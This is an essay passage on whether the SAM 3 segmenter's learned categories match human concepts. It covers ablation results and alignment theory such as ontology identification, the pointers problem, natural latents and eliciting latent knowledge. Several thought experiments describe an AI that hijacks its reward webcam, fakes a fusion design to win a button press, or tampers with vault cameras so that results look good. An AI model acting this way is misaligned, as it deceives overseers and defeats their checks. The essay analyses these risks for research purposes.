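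Carion and colleagues separate the presence score from the query scores because determining whether a phrase applies often takes the whole picture, while finding an object's position is a local task. They found that making every query do both interfered with localisation. They call the presence token's task recognition and the queries' task localisation, but the names can mislead. The presence token indicates only whether a word applies to anything in the picture, so the queries are still needed to identify which objects it covers. In a picture with a dog and a cat, for example, the presence score for "dog" should be high, and the query on the cat has to score low.

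For each picture to which the phrase applies, training pairs every annotated mask with one query, choosing the pairs that fit best overall. It then raises the scores of the paired queries and lowers the others. If an annotator gave the reflected bear a mask, training raises the "teddy bear" score of a query that lands on the reflection, and if the annotator left it out, training lowers that score. The annotator's decision at the exhaustivity check therefore helps determine what the model identifies as a teddy bear.

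Some decisions about category membership come from rules. For datasets with a fixed class list, Carion and colleagues used their ontology to supply synonyms and to ensure that anything labelled "canoe" also counts as a "boat". They also trained the model to treat slurs and subjective descriptions, such as "a smart person", as phrases that apply to nothing. This is a sensible precaution, but an empty result can mean either that the image contains no match or that the model has learned to reject the phrase, and the presence score doesn't distinguish the two.

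The order of training matters too. After the encoders have learned from captions, the whole detector trains on masks with phrases, including the large machine-labelled set, and on unnamed masks from SA-1B. In a fifth of the image-phrase pairs, the researchers replace the phrase with a visual prompt, so the model also learns to find similar objects without words. The next stage drops the machine-labelled data, keeps only the most carefully checked labels and adds the presence token, whose score can suppress every mask. The model can already segment by phrase at this point, and the new stage is fairly brief, at about 5,000 steps compared with 95,000 for the stage before.

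### What changed in SAM 3.1

SAM 3 follows each object in a video separately, so it needs more computation as the number of objects rises. Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026) describes an update that avoids this by putting the objects in groups that each share one memory, while keeping a small vector for each object to tell them apart. At 128 objects, Carion and colleagues measured a speed-up of 5.2 times, while the model card for Meta's *SAM 3.1* gives about seven. Accuracy on video improves on most tests of following an object that the user has already marked, but falls slightly on some tests with text prompts.

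The release also includes a newly trained detector, which could have changed the categories. Wu and colleagues compared how often each version gave a confident detection on 15 test sets. The two sets of results had a rank correlation of 0.99, which suggests that the categories barely changed. In June 2026, Carion and colleagues' code repository still listed SAM 3.1 as the latest update.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

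In an ablation experiment, researchers train several versions of a model that differ in one ingredient and compare their scores. Carion and colleagues report three numbers for each version:

- *IL_MCC* measures whether the model is right about a phrase applying to an image at all, however good or bad its masks are. It is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for answers unrelated to the truth.
- *pmF1* measures how well the masks match the annotators' masks, using only images to which the phrase does apply.
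- *cgF1*, the main score, is 100 times the product of the two. In the formula pmF1 is a fraction, but the table gives it out of 100.

| Experiment | Version | cgF1 | IL_MCC | pmF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard negatives per image | 0 | 28.3 | 0.44 | 62.4 |
| | 5 | 39.4 | 0.62 | 62.9 |
| | 15 | 41.8 | 0.67 | 62.4 |
| | 30 | 43.0 | 0.68 | 62.8 |
| Presence head | Without | 50.7 | 0.77 | 65.4 |
| | With | 52.2 | 0.82 | 63.4 |
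| Training data | External datasets only | 23.7 | 0.46 | 50.4 |
| | External and machine-labelled | 32.8 | 0.57 | 56.9 |
| | External and high-quality | 45.5 | 0.71 | 64.0 |
| | All three | 47.4 | 0.74 | 63.8 |

Scores are comparable only within an experiment, because the training runs differed between experiments. The versions tested were also smaller than the released model or trained for less time.

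Hard negatives have the clearest effect. Increasing them from none to 30 per image raises IL_MCC from 0.44 to 0.68 and leaves pmF1 unchanged. The first five account for three quarters of the gain. By default, the ablated models skipped the stage that adds the presence token, so evidence that a phrase is wrong seems to be enough to improve recognition without a separate component for it.

The presence head (the presence token plus the small network that reads it) raises cgF1 by 1.5 and IL_MCC by 0.05 but lowers pmF1 by 2 points. In a further experiment with the presence head in place, pmF1 was 65.5 when training left the query scores alone on images where the phrase applies to nothing. It was 64.2 when training pushed all the scores down on those images, which is the usual practice in detectors of this kind. This fits the researchers' account, since training a query to score low because the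 object is absent does little to help it locate such objects.

The training data make the largest difference. SAM 3 scores 23.7 with only the external datasets and 47.4 with all three sources. How much each source adds depends on which others are already included. Machine-labelled data add 9.1 points to the external datasets but only 1.9 when the high-quality data are already there, and all of that 1.9-point gain is in IL_MCC. The table therefore can't be used to work out what share of SAM 3's categories came from each source.

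Carion and colleagues also replaced the encoders, retraining on the same high-quality data each time. With image and text encoders trained together on captions, the model reached a cgF1 of 43.2. Replacing the text encoder with one that had not been trained alongside the image encoder lowered the score to 38.1. Also replacing the image encoder with DINOv2, which was trained without captions, lowered it to 35.3. Most of the loss therefore came from breaking the match between words and images, and the rest from giving up captions in the image encoder. However, the encoders also differ in other ways, including how much data they were trained on. For this experiment, the researchers report only cgF1 on the main benchmark, so the results don't show whether the captions helped with outlines or with words.

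### Are boundary and membership learned separately?

When only the hard negatives in training changed, SAM 3's IL_MCC improved and its mask score stayed the same. This shows that the model can get better at judging phrases without its masks getting better or worse. It is limited evidence that the two abilities are separable, because the correct answer to a hard negative is no mask, so these examples could hardly have taught the model anything about outlines. The improvement in IL_MCC is also unsurprising, since the benchmark itself contains many hard negatives.

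Carion and colleagues tracked two parts of the benchmark while they added training data. One part uses ordinary phrases from captions, and the other uses fine-grained food and drink names from the ontology, such as "kefir" and "pastille". The phrases in the machine-labelled data came from captions and did not target the food names. The high-quality data covered both parts and could have improved results on both, so it provides a stronger test.

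| Training data | Caption phrases: IL_MCC | Caption phrases: pmF1 | Food names: IL_MCC | Food names: pmF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External datasets only | 0.45 | 47.7 | 0.45 | 45.4 |
| With 1% of machine-labelled data | 0.58 | 53.7 | 0.44 | 59.1 |
| With 45% of machine-labelled data | 0.64 | 53.6 | 0.51 | 59.6 |
| With 1% of high-quality data | 0.56 | 54.6 | 0.55 | 60.7 |
| With all high-quality data | 0.71 | 57.1 | 0.77 | 68.9 |

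The first 1% of machine-labelled data raised pmF1 on the food names by almost 14 points. It had practically no effect on the model's ability to tell whether those names applied, although it raised IL_MCC, which measures that ability, by 0.13 on caption phrases. Training on other phrases therefore helped SAM 3 mask a pastille when one was in the picture, but not recognise whether one was there. This is the best support in the ablations for the idea that learning to find boundaries carries over to new cases better than learning to judge membership.

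The comparison with the high-quality data is less controlled, because 1% of that set is about half a million masks, while 1% of the machine-labelled set is about 14 million. Training on the smaller sample still gave slightly better results on the food names, and much better recognition of when they applied, presumably because the sample included names of that kind.

But pmF1 depends on which objects a model masks as well as how accurately it outlines them. If a plate holds pastilles and chocolates and the prompt names only one of them, a model that masks both with perfect edges will still lose points. The 9-point difference in pmF1 between the machine-labelled and the full high-quality data may come partly from fewer such mistakes and partly from better outlines, but the reported scores do not separate the two.

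The two scores also depend on each other through the threshold of 0.5. In the test with the AI verifiers, the first step replaced SAM 3's presence score with a verifier's estimate and left the masks unchanged. IL_MCC rose from 0.82 to 0.86, as expected, but pmF1 also rose, from 65.9 to 70.8. Carion and colleagues explain that the new score calibrates the object scores better. A good mask is not counted if a low presence score keeps it below the threshold, so poor judgements about whether the phrase applied had lowered pmF1 by about 5 points. Adding the presence head lowered pmF1 by 2 points, possibly for a similar reason.

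Experiments on the finished model avoid some of these problems. On photographs of camouflaged animals and other hidden objects, SAM 3 gave a confident detection for "camouflaged object" on only 2% of the images, and its masks had an average overlap of 0.010 with the human ones. When Wu and colleagues set the presence score to 1 and changed nothing else, the overlap rose to 0.469, which shows that the model already had the information about location. This test is much more direct than comparing two training runs because it concerns one set of learned weights.

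Fixing SAM 3's presence score at 1 doesn't establish that the model has the concept of camouflage but fails to output it. On the same photographs, the map for "camouflaged animal" had an overlap of 0.767 with the human-drawn mask, and the map for the animal's own name had an overlap of 0.797. The word "animal" alone might account for most of the overlap for "camouflaged animal". Every test image also contained what the prompt described, so a model that always marked the most likely animal would do well. With the score fixed at 1, the model also can't indicate that nothing in an image matches the prompt.

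Wu and colleagues then trained a separate system, UNVEIL, in which the presence component cannot influence the features that produce the maps. Removing this barrier lowered scores on only 8 of the 15 test sets, which is weak evidence that the two tasks interfere with each other. UNVEIL also learned two conflicting conventions for the words "salient" and "camouflaged", using an extra learned vector to indicate which convention to follow. If the same method worked for "mirror" or "teddy bear", a user could choose whether frames and reflections count, although someone would first have to label the data both ways.

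These results support a modest version of the claim. SAM 3 uses different evidence to learn whether a word applies to a scene than it uses to learn objects' outlines, and outlining transfers more easily. It is much less certain that the model learns which objects a word covers separately from where those objects end, because the same queries handle both tasks and the same score measures both.

Even this partial separation is useful in practice. Carion and colleagues extended SAM 3 to food without new human labels, after excluding food from the training of both SAM 3 and its AI verifiers. For each specific food name, they used the ontology to find a broader word that the model handled well, took the model's masks for that word, and had the verifiers check them against the specific name. For kefir, SAM 3 might outline the drinks and a verifier identify which of them is kefir. As they added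 more of this data, mixed with general high-quality data, the model nearly matched one trained with human-checked food labels. The outlines came from SAM 3, and much of the knowledge of what kefir is probably came from the text and images used to train the verifier's language model.

### What an ablation cannot identify

All of these experiments measure agreement with annotators on test images, so they cannot distinguish concepts that produce the same masks on those images. On a benchmark without realistic dolls, a version of SAM 3 that applies "child" only to children will score the same on that word as one that also applies it to dolls. Removing hard negatives from training might lower both scores by the same amount. This would show that hard negatives matter, but not which concept either model had.

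Averages hide differences of this kind even when the test images contain them. The rise in IL_MCC from 0.44 to 0.68 covers a very large number of phrases, so it could include a large improvement on cat breeds and none on dolls. That would make sense if most of the hard negatives were neighbours in a taxonomy. Checking this would require identifying cases where the two concepts disagree and scoring them separately.

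Whether a higher benchmark score is an improvement depends on how the model will be used. In the encoder experiment, Carion and colleagues used a second benchmark, COCO-O, which tests detectors on sketches, cartoons and paintings as well as photographs. With the same text encoder, the caption-trained image encoder scored 39.6 and DINOv2 scored 31.9. They reasonably describe this as robustness, because the benchmark labels a cartoon dog as a dog. But for a robot that has to tell a child from a framed picture of one, a model that applied "child" less readily to pictures might be the better choice, even though this would lower its COCO-O score.

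## Theoretical arguments: does sharing a label mean sharing an object?

Ablations don't settle whether a segmenter has learned to pick out children or whatever an annotator would have marked as a child. Alignment researchers were debating a general version of this question well before SAM. Most of their arguments concern imaginary agents with unlimited computing power or perfect rationality, so they have to be adapted to apply to a segmenter, and some fail when adapted.

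### A goal written in one model of the world

*Ontology identification problem*, an article on the alignment theory website Arbital, describes a machine that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is much easier to define than a child's safety, because it can be measured by counting the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The example deliberately leaves out human values, so any remaining difficulty is in connecting a goal to the things it refers to.

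The programmers may still be wrong about what the world consists of, in which case their definition will mention things that aren't basic. Even if they are right, they may not know how the machine's model represents the world. This second problem is normal with a segmenter, because none of its hundreds of millions of parameters is labelled "child".

Arbital starts with AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computer program that could be producing its sensory input. Programmers can interpret the output of such a program, because it predicts what the agent's webcam will show, but not its inner workings, because a program that predicts well may represent the world in any format. They can therefore reward the agent only for what the webcam shows, and an agent rewarded for pictures of diamonds could take over the webcam and show it pictures of diamonds.

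An obvious repair is to restrict the agent's hypotheses to one format. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not nuclei, so they only allow hypotheses in which the world consists of indivisible atoms. Each carbon atom is a token of type 6 with a list of its neighbours, so a short program can count the diamond in any future the agent considers. Then the agent encounters evidence of quantum physics. Since none of its hypotheses contains a nucleus, the simplest one that still fits is that a giant computer, itself built from indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the webcam. The agent carries on maximising diamond, but in the imaginary universe outside that computer. It gives no value to real diamonds, because no hypothesis represents them as type-6 tokens.

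A person in this position would decide that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along. Arbital calls this step *utility rebinding* and offers no formula for it. The step also involves choices that the old definition left open, such as whether carbon-14, with its two extra neutrons, counts as carbon. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, once we know that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have some of them.

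New physics is unlikely to be a problem for a household robot, but Arbital expects the difficulty to arise much sooner, whenever a better way of computing changes how the machine represents diamonds. Something similar happens each time engineers retrain a segmenter. The new detector in SAM 3.1 presumably represents teddy bears differently, but a goal that uses the phrase "teddy bear" carries over. This is a point in favour of language supervision, since a word can remain usable after a change of representation that would break a hand-written definition.

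A critic in the discussion under Arbital's article makes a similar point about the theory, arguing that nobody would seriously try to specify a valuable thing by hand, and that whatever process first taught the machine a word could teach it again under a new physics. The critic came to think that the problem was largely an artefact of the diamond example, but accepted that it is hard to get agents to care about things in the real world. I find the criticism convincing for hand-written definitions, but it doesn't help where the machine learned the word only from pictures and labels, because repeating the process will produce another concept that fits pictures and labels.

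One of Arbital's suggestions is to identify diamonds as the causes of labelled pictures of diamonds, which is close to the aim of training on masks. But a picture has many causes. The causes of a jeweller's photograph include the stone, which may be glass, as well as the lighting, the camera and the wish to sell. Arbital recommends that the machine query its programmers when several causes fit, which works if the machine detects the ambiguity and a person answers. In SAM 3's data engine, an AI verifier often answered in place of a person.

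### Values as functions of things nobody observes

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, locates the difficulty in the person rather than the machine. He models a person as an ideal reasoner who holds beliefs about many variables and acts to maximise expected utility. Most of these variables are *latent*, meaning the person infers them and never observes them directly. For example, a parent infers from light and sound that a child is in the room and is well. The parent's utility depends on whether the child is well, so it is a function of a latent variable.

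This makes the goal hard to specify to a machine for three reasons. First, people care about the actual state of the latent variable, not their estimate of it, so falsely reassuring a parent that their child is well doesn't achieve what the parent wants. Second, people care about high-level things like children and trees, and a machine couldn't work out from a complete list of atoms which ones matter. Third, some of a person's latent variables may correspond to nothing, as when someone wants ghosts to be happy. Wentworth's problem is to say which functions of which variables, in the world or in the machine's model, correspond to the person's latent variables, and what "correspond" means.

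In his opening case, a machine shows someone photographs from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. A genocide is taking place in one world, but few of its photographs show it. The person gives low rankings only to worlds in which mass graves appear in the photographs, so the machine learns to keep mass graves out of the news. Annotators of segmentation data are in much the same position because they see only a photograph of the scene.

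A calculation in the comments on Wentworth's article shows why watching people's choices wouldn't settle the matter. Write *a* for an action, *o* for what the person will observe, *z* for the latent variable and *u*(*z*) for the person's utility. The expected utility of the action is

Σₒ P(*o* | *a*) · *v*(*o*, *a*), where *v*(*o*, *a*) = Σ_z P(*z* | *o*, *a*) · *u*(*z*)

The new function *v* depends only on actions and observations. An agent that cared about *v* itself would make the same choices as the parent, so we can't tell from the parent's behaviour whether the parent cares about *u* or *v*. The difference matters when someone else takes over the goal, because *v* has the parent's beliefs built into it. Suppose the parent thinks that a quiet picture on the baby monitor means a 99% chance that the child is safe, and doesn't know that the picture can freeze. A machine that maximises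 *v* gives a frozen picture the same 0.99, even if its own model includes the fault. A machine that maximises *u* using its own beliefs would go and check. An annotator's label is more like *v* than *u*, since it depends on the image and on what the annotator believes about such images.

Several commenters doubted that the problem is as deep as Wentworth thinks. One argued that an advanced AI will understand English, so we can find the matching variables just by describing what we mean. Wentworth replied that a machine can understand what someone means and still do something else. If its reward comes from a button, and a person promises to press the button in return for a fusion generator design, the machine may supply a design whose side effects appear only after the press. The commenter answered that this is a problem of motivation, not of finding the variables. That seems right to me,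 and the distinction is useful for segmenters, which have no motives. A segmenter can have a representation of the child even if the score that engineers build from its output doesn't depend on the child. In a small example, SAM 3 located nearly the right region for the prompt "see-through object" and then suppressed the mask.

Another objection was that people have no unique set of values to find, only better and worse descriptions of what they want, as 22/7 and 355/113 both approximate π. Wentworth accepts that a person's preferences may leave some options unranked, but points out that each description would still be a function of latent variables. Similarly, there may be no right answer about whether a mirror's mask should include its frame, but a mask on a doll is still wrong for a robot that has to protect a child. The problem of ghosts matters less for segmentation, because children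 and teddy bears exist.

Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, separates several problems that readers had run together. People can't fully work out what their own values imply, and a small amount of information has to be enough to direct a machine towards all of those values. Many different values fit the same behaviour, and Demski cites a result by Stuart Armstrong that a preference for simple explanations doesn't remove this ambiguity. A machine may also lack the concepts in which people state their values, which Demski takes to be Wentworth's main subject, and it may have an incentive to change what people want. Goodhart's law underlies all of these problems. Optimising an approximation of what someone wants tends to make the approximation worse.

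Demski's main example is depression, which people talk about as one hidden condition but many psychologists think is a set of problems that reinforce each other. A machine asked to help with depression might model all the links between these problems and have no single variable for depression. It shouldn't just convince people that they are cured, and it would do badly if it went back to the cruder human model. Demski suggests starting from the perspective of the person who wants help. We can judge that a machine tracks depression well if we have reason to believe that its estimate correlates with the truth, as we might trust an outstanding psychiatrist's diagnosis over our own. Correlation with our own estimate isn't enough, since a machine could achieve that by fooling us.

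Segmentation benchmarks measure the kind of correlation that Demski warns against, because they compare the model's mask with an annotator's. For most photographs, the difference between matching the annotator and being right hardly matters, since annotators are nearly always right about where the child is. When it does matter, annotators can make better labels by gathering more evidence. To learn which ducks on a pond are alive, for example, they could walk up to them, or watch the video until the live ones fly away, and then label the earlier frame. This takes more work than judging a still photograph, but the difficulty is practical rather than philosophical.

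### Two concepts that fit the same labels

Only a few images in a dataset may distinguish two concepts that a model could learn. Suppose annotators have labelled 100,000 pictures according to whether they contain a bird, and a model might learn either "living bird" or "bird-shaped thing". Both concepts match the annotators' labels on 99,800 of the pictures. The other 200 show decoys, garden ornaments and museum models, and the annotators labelled 90% of these "bird".

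| Concept | Matches on the 99,800 | Matches on the 200 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living bird | 99,800 | 20 | 99.82% |
| Bird-shaped thing | 99,800 | 180 | 99.98% |

Either concept would classify pictures very well, but the data heavily favour the bird-shaped thing. If each label has an independent 1% chance of departing from the true concept, each picture that fits only one concept multiplies the odds in that concept's favour by 0.99/0.01, or 99. The bird-shaped thing leads by 180 − 20 = 160 such pictures, so the odds in its favour are 99¹⁶⁰ to 1, or about 10³¹⁹ to 1. With a 10% chance of error, they are still above 10¹⁵² to 1. A learner would need an extremely strong prior preference for living birds to overcome these odds, and ten times as much data of the same kind would multiply the exponent by ten.

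The annotators are using the word correctly. People do call a decoy a bird, just as the Open Images rules label a statue of a horse "horse". But someone who wants to protect birds cares about the living animals.

Suppose a planner uses the learned concept to count birds, and it can add either 3 living birds or 300 plastic models to a garden. If the concept is "living bird", these actions score 3 and 0, so the planner adds the living birds. If it is "bird-shaped thing", they score 3 and 300, so the planner adds the models. The two concepts differ in accuracy by only 0.16 percentage points, but they lead to opposite decisions. Accounting for uncertainty doesn't help much. If the planner gives probability *p* to "living bird" and averages the scores, the living birds are worth 3 and the models are worth 300 × (1 − *p*), so it will choose the living birds only if *p* is above 0.99.

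I chose the second action to affect only the 200 pictures where the concepts disagree, and most actions would add no plastic birds. The example shows that tiny disagreements can matter enormously to a planner, but not that a planner would often find them.

The calculation also assumes that annotators' mistakes are independent. A more sophisticated learner might consider the hypothesis that "bird" refers only to living birds but annotators habitually apply it to model birds too. This hypothesis predicts the same labels as "bird-shaped thing", so no number of labels would separate the two, and the choice would depend on the learner's prior assumptions. If the instructions had excluded model birds from the start, and annotators had called only 10% of them "bird", the odds would have favoured "living bird" by the same huge factor. The instructions would then need separate rules for stuffed and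 robotic birds.

Taken too far, though, this kind of argument would rule out learning altogether. Any finite set of cat and dog photographs is consistent with countless strange concepts, yet classifiers still learn to tell cats from dogs. Some concepts are evidently much easier to learn than others, and the optimistic reply is about which concepts those are.

### The case that capable learners already have the concept

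In *Alignment By Default* (2020), published before *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that training might produce a machine with the right values even if nobody solves these problems. He notes that a simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the information there is about the trees, but nothing in it picks out a tree. In some neural networks, however, researchers have found a single neuron, or a simple combination of several, that responds to trees, although nobody designed it to. This happens across many architectures and datasets.

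Wentworth argues that "tree" is a *natural abstraction*. Most details of a tree, such as the pattern of its bark, don't detectably affect things far away, because noise drowns them out. A concept is a natural abstraction if it summarises whatever does affect distant things and doesn't depend much on how one defines "distant". A network with limited capacity predicts better if it uses such summaries, so networks and people should arrive at similar ones.

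If this is right, the learner already has the concept before it sees any labels and needs only enough of them to indicate which of its concepts the user means. Wentworth even hopes the labels will be poor, because good ones would let the learner work out how people produced them. It would then predict the labels more accurately by modelling the annotators than by using the concept. The data therefore have to be good enough to select the right concept but too poor to reveal the labelling process, and he concedes that it may be impossible to meet both conditions.

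In the bird example, a random sample of 50 of the 100,000 pictures has about a 90% chance of containing no model birds. The labels would then fit both concepts equally well, and a learner that found "living bird" easier to represent would adopt it. With all 100,000 pictures, the labels fit "bird-shaped thing" better by enough that the learner would adopt that concept instead. On this account, a small sample could be safer than a large one, though SAM 3's training set is probably far too large for this to apply.

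Wentworth gives about a 70% chance that networks trained to predict the world will contain a simple representation of human values. If they do, he thinks there is a 10 to 20% chance that further training on human feedback will use it. He gives the whole route about a 10% chance of working. Objects should be easier than values, because a segmenter needs only concepts like "tree" and "human", which he is much more confident are natural abstractions.

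A later paper, *Natural Latents* (2025), makes the idea precise. Let *X*₁, …, *X*ₙ be the parts of some system and Λ a latent variable in someone's model of it. Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

- *Mediation*: given Λ, the parts are independent, so that P(*X*₁, …, *X*ₙ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × … × P(*X*ₙ | Λ). Anything the parts have in common goes through Λ.
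- *Redundancy*: each part alone carries all the information about Λ that the parts carry together, so that P(Λ | *X*₁, …, *X*ₙ) = P(Λ | *X*ᵢ) for every *i*.

The standard example is a gas at a steady temperature, divided into well-separated chunks. Every chunk has the same temperature, so we can find it by measuring any one of them. Once we know the temperature, learning the detailed state of one chunk gives us no further information about another.

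The two conditions are useful because they allow translation between models. Take the exact case, in which any single part fixes the value of Λ. Suppose a second agent makes the same predictions about the parts but uses a different latent variable, M, which satisfies mediation. Given M, the parts *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, but each still fixes Λ. Two independent quantities can't always give the same value unless that value is constant. So once M is known, Λ has only one possible value, and the second agent can calculate it. *Natural Latents* also claims that, without further constraints, no other kind of latent variable comes with this guarantee.

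The natural latents argument is the best answer I know to the diamond maximiser, because it gives conditions under which a concept in one model must also be recoverable from another. But both agents have to be modelling the same parts, and a person and a segmenter usually aren't. In a still photograph, the beak, the wings and the outline of the tail each suggest a bird's shape, and that shape accounts for most of what they have in common. A good decoy has all of these parts, so over still photographs "bird-shaped thing" may be at least as close to a natural latent as "living bird" is. For someone who spends a morning by the pond, the parts include calls, warmth and sudden flight, which "living bird" explains much better. Captions and video should give a model some of this wider evidence, though it's hard to say how much.

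Natural abstraction greatly reduces the number of plausible concepts, which makes a capable learner unlikely to end up with an arbitrary one such as "bird or teapot". But in the decoy case, both of the remaining concepts are fairly natural, so the choice between them depends on the labels.

### Learning what people would say

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the most developed reply to this optimism. It describes an AI that controls a vault containing a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes camera footage and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the AI carries out actions whose results look good to them. Some of these actions swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow,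 or it couldn't predict the footage so accurately.

Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a second output, the *reporter*, which answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer and hope that it generalises to the rest. Two quite different reporters would do well in this training:

- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and reports "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag".
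- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that answer.

They agree in every case where people judge correctly, so training on those cases can't distinguish them. If people sometimes make mistakes, the simulator does better because it reproduces the mistakes. The bird data have the same problem. A third concept, "whatever an annotator would call a bird", matches all 100,000 labels, including those for the 20 models that the annotators rejected, so it fits the labels better than either of the other two concepts.

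The argument about the vault is stronger for a segmenter in one respect and weaker in another. Simulating a person's reasoning seems to require a lot of computation, but an annotator's verdict on a still photograph takes seconds and depends mostly on what is visible, so a network can probably predict it with little computation. But a segmenter with one photograph may have no hidden information to extract. If the fake diamond looks perfect, nothing in the photograph reveals it. The argument is strongest when engineers connect the segmenter to a model that predicts the effects of actions, because that model might represent the swap while the score is still computed from the mask.

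In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC took the view that better data alone probably wouldn't be enough and that training would also have to depend on the model's internal structure. Preferring simple reporters isn't an obvious fix, because translating an enormous predictor could take more computation than imitating a person. These are worst-case arguments, and ARC left open whether such situations would come up in practice.

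ARC's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters for being sensitive to what is really happening. Two worlds could produce identical footage even if the diamond is safe in one and a thief has taken it and hacked the camera in the other. The simulator must give the same answer in both worlds because it depends only on the footage, while the translator can give different answers. Rewarding different answers would count against the simulator, but it wouldn't by itself ensure that the answers differed for the right reason.

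*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* provides some evidence that a real network can keep the information a user needs while its output follows another rule. The researchers trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then fitted linear classifiers to the models' internal activations. These classifiers, especially those fitted to the middle layers, usually recovered the correct answer even when the model's output was wrong. However, the researchers had planted the rule themselves, which made it much easier to know what to look for than it would be with a segmenter's concept of a child.

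ARC describes its problem as closely related to ontology identification, and some respondents tried to show that no automatic method could solve it safely. Suppose a method learns from cases that people can judge, never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and always finds at least one correct "yes" outside its training data. One can then add that new case to the training data and run the method again. If this process never gets stuck, it ends with a system that answers every case correctly, however strange.

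The respondents found this hard to believe and gave the example of a dog surgically turned into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve because its body couldn't digest any food on Earth. Doing the same to a diamond wouldn't matter. To apply "healthy" and "in the vault" correctly in these cases, a system would need to know what people want from dogs and diamonds, and it is hard to see how it could have learned this from a list of easy factual answers.

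Critics disputed almost every step. They argued that repeating a calculation can't add information that wasn't in the original data and assumptions. Real methods make occasional errors, and half a million rounds with an error rate of one in a thousand would almost certainly produce a wrong "yes". The critics also objected that the argument depends mostly on the assumption that a useful new predictor is always available. A system could also answer "ambiguous" about the mirrored dog, leaving the planner to choose outcomes that are clearly good. The respondents acknowledged that they had no proof of impossibility.

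I think the critics have the stronger argument, and their last suggestion is the most practical. But SAM 3 has no separate way to indicate that a case is ambiguous, and a system that did would have to recognise which changes matter. Engineers often train vision models on left-right flipped photographs and keep the labels the same, which is harmless for a dog but wrong for a road sign that points left. They need to know what a label is for before they can decide whether flipping is safe.

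### What the theorems on object slots guarantee

Other researchers ask whether a model could find objects without labels. *Object-centric* models describe an image with several vectors, called slots, and are designed to use one for each object. An *identifiability theorem* states conditions under which any model that fits the data must recover the true slots. Brady and colleagues (2023) proved one of the clearest such theorems in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*.

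The theorem assumes that a function *f* produces each image from the true slots, *x* = *f*(*z*₁, …, *z*_K), and that *f* has three properties. It is smooth and invertible, so the image fully determines the slots. It is *compositional*, which means that each pixel responds to small changes in at most one slot. And each object is *irreducible*, which means that its pixels don't divide into two groups that vary separately. If the learned model is also compositional and reconstructs the images perfectly, then each learned slot contains the same information as exactly one true slot, though the slots may be in a different order and encode their objects differently. The proof doesn't require objects to appear independently of one another, so the result can hold even when bears usually appear near children.

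This is a strong result about boundaries because it derives objects from how images vary, without a human deciding where one thing ends. But ordinary photographs violate its assumptions. When the child's fingers move, they uncover parts of the bear, so pixels at the edge depend on both the fingers and the bear. The hidden part of the bear also leaves no trace in the image, so the image can't determine it.

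If the mirror stays still, moving the bear changes both the bear's pixels and those of its reflection. The two groups of pixels vary together, so by the definition of irreducibility they form one object with two regions. The theorem's account of what counts as an object is coherent, but it matches neither PASCAL VOC's convention for reflections nor Barriuso's.

Even if all the assumptions hold, a robot still has to find out which slot to protect. The theorem doesn't fix the order of the slots, so a slot's number doesn't indicate what it holds. A user could click on the child, which supplies only three bits of information when there are eight slots, but this identifies one child in one picture. For the next picture, the robot needs a rule for determining from a slot's contents whether it holds a child. That rule has to come from labels or some other source outside the theorem, so the problems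 of the decoy and the doll return.

The first assumption, that the image determines every slot, also limits the theorem. Scenes that look exactly alike must have identical slots, so the slots can't distinguish a real diamond from a perfect fake, or a living bird from a perfect model. Wentworth's problem is about variables that observations don't determine, which the theorem excludes. The theorem could remove much of the need for people to draw outlines, but it would barely help with the question of membership.

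### What each position predicts

These arguments imply different results for tests of real segmenters. Optimists can either credit the human labels with the match or think that capable learners would have found most of the concepts anyway.

| Evidence | Human labels secure the match | Learners find the concepts anyway | Labels secure only agreement on familiar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with annotators | It approaches the level at which people agree with each other, for rare phrases as well as common ones | It is high even with few labels | It is high on familiar images and uneven on rare or borderline cases |
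| Learners without human masks or words | They miss many objects that people name, or divide them differently | They find mostly the same objects, whatever their design | They may match people's outlines, but not which objects a word covers |
| Edited and unfamiliar images | Errors are few, resemble human doubts and disappear after some extra labelling | Performance holds up as long as the edit leaves the real kind of thing intact | Confident errors cluster where appearance and kind come apart |
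| Optimisation against the output | A higher score continues to mean more of the valued object | The same, if the score uses the concept the model learned before it saw labels | The score rises while the valued object stays the same or disappears |

High agreement on ordinary photographs is the least informative result because it is consistent with all three columns. Success by label-free learners would support the natural abstraction hypothesis most if it extended to groups of objects, since many different learners could find edges simply because edges are conspicuous. With edited images, the kind of error matters more than the number of errors. A model that applies "bird" to a decoy may be following its annotators' convention perfectly. A case would count against the first column only if the model's label differed from what those same annotators say about the new picture.

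Optimisation is the harshest test of the optimists' view, though a failure would need careful interpretation. If a planner fills the garden with plastic birds, the segmenter may have learned the wrong concept, or it may contain a good representation of living birds that isn't reflected in the score. Distinguishing these possibilities would require looking inside the model as well as at its masks. Optimisation could also produce evidence against the pessimists. If increasingly powerful searches kept failing to find anything that scored highly as a bird without being one, it would be hard to maintain that the human and machine concepts differ in any way that matters for a robot.

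## Benchmark scores and how far human annotators agree

If human labels make a segmenter's categories match people's, the segmenter should agree with annotators about as well as the annotators agree with each other. Whether SAM 3 does depends a good deal on how researchers measure agreement.

### From overlapping masks to one score

The basic measure is *intersection over union* (IoU), the overlap of two masks divided by their combined area:

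IoU(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

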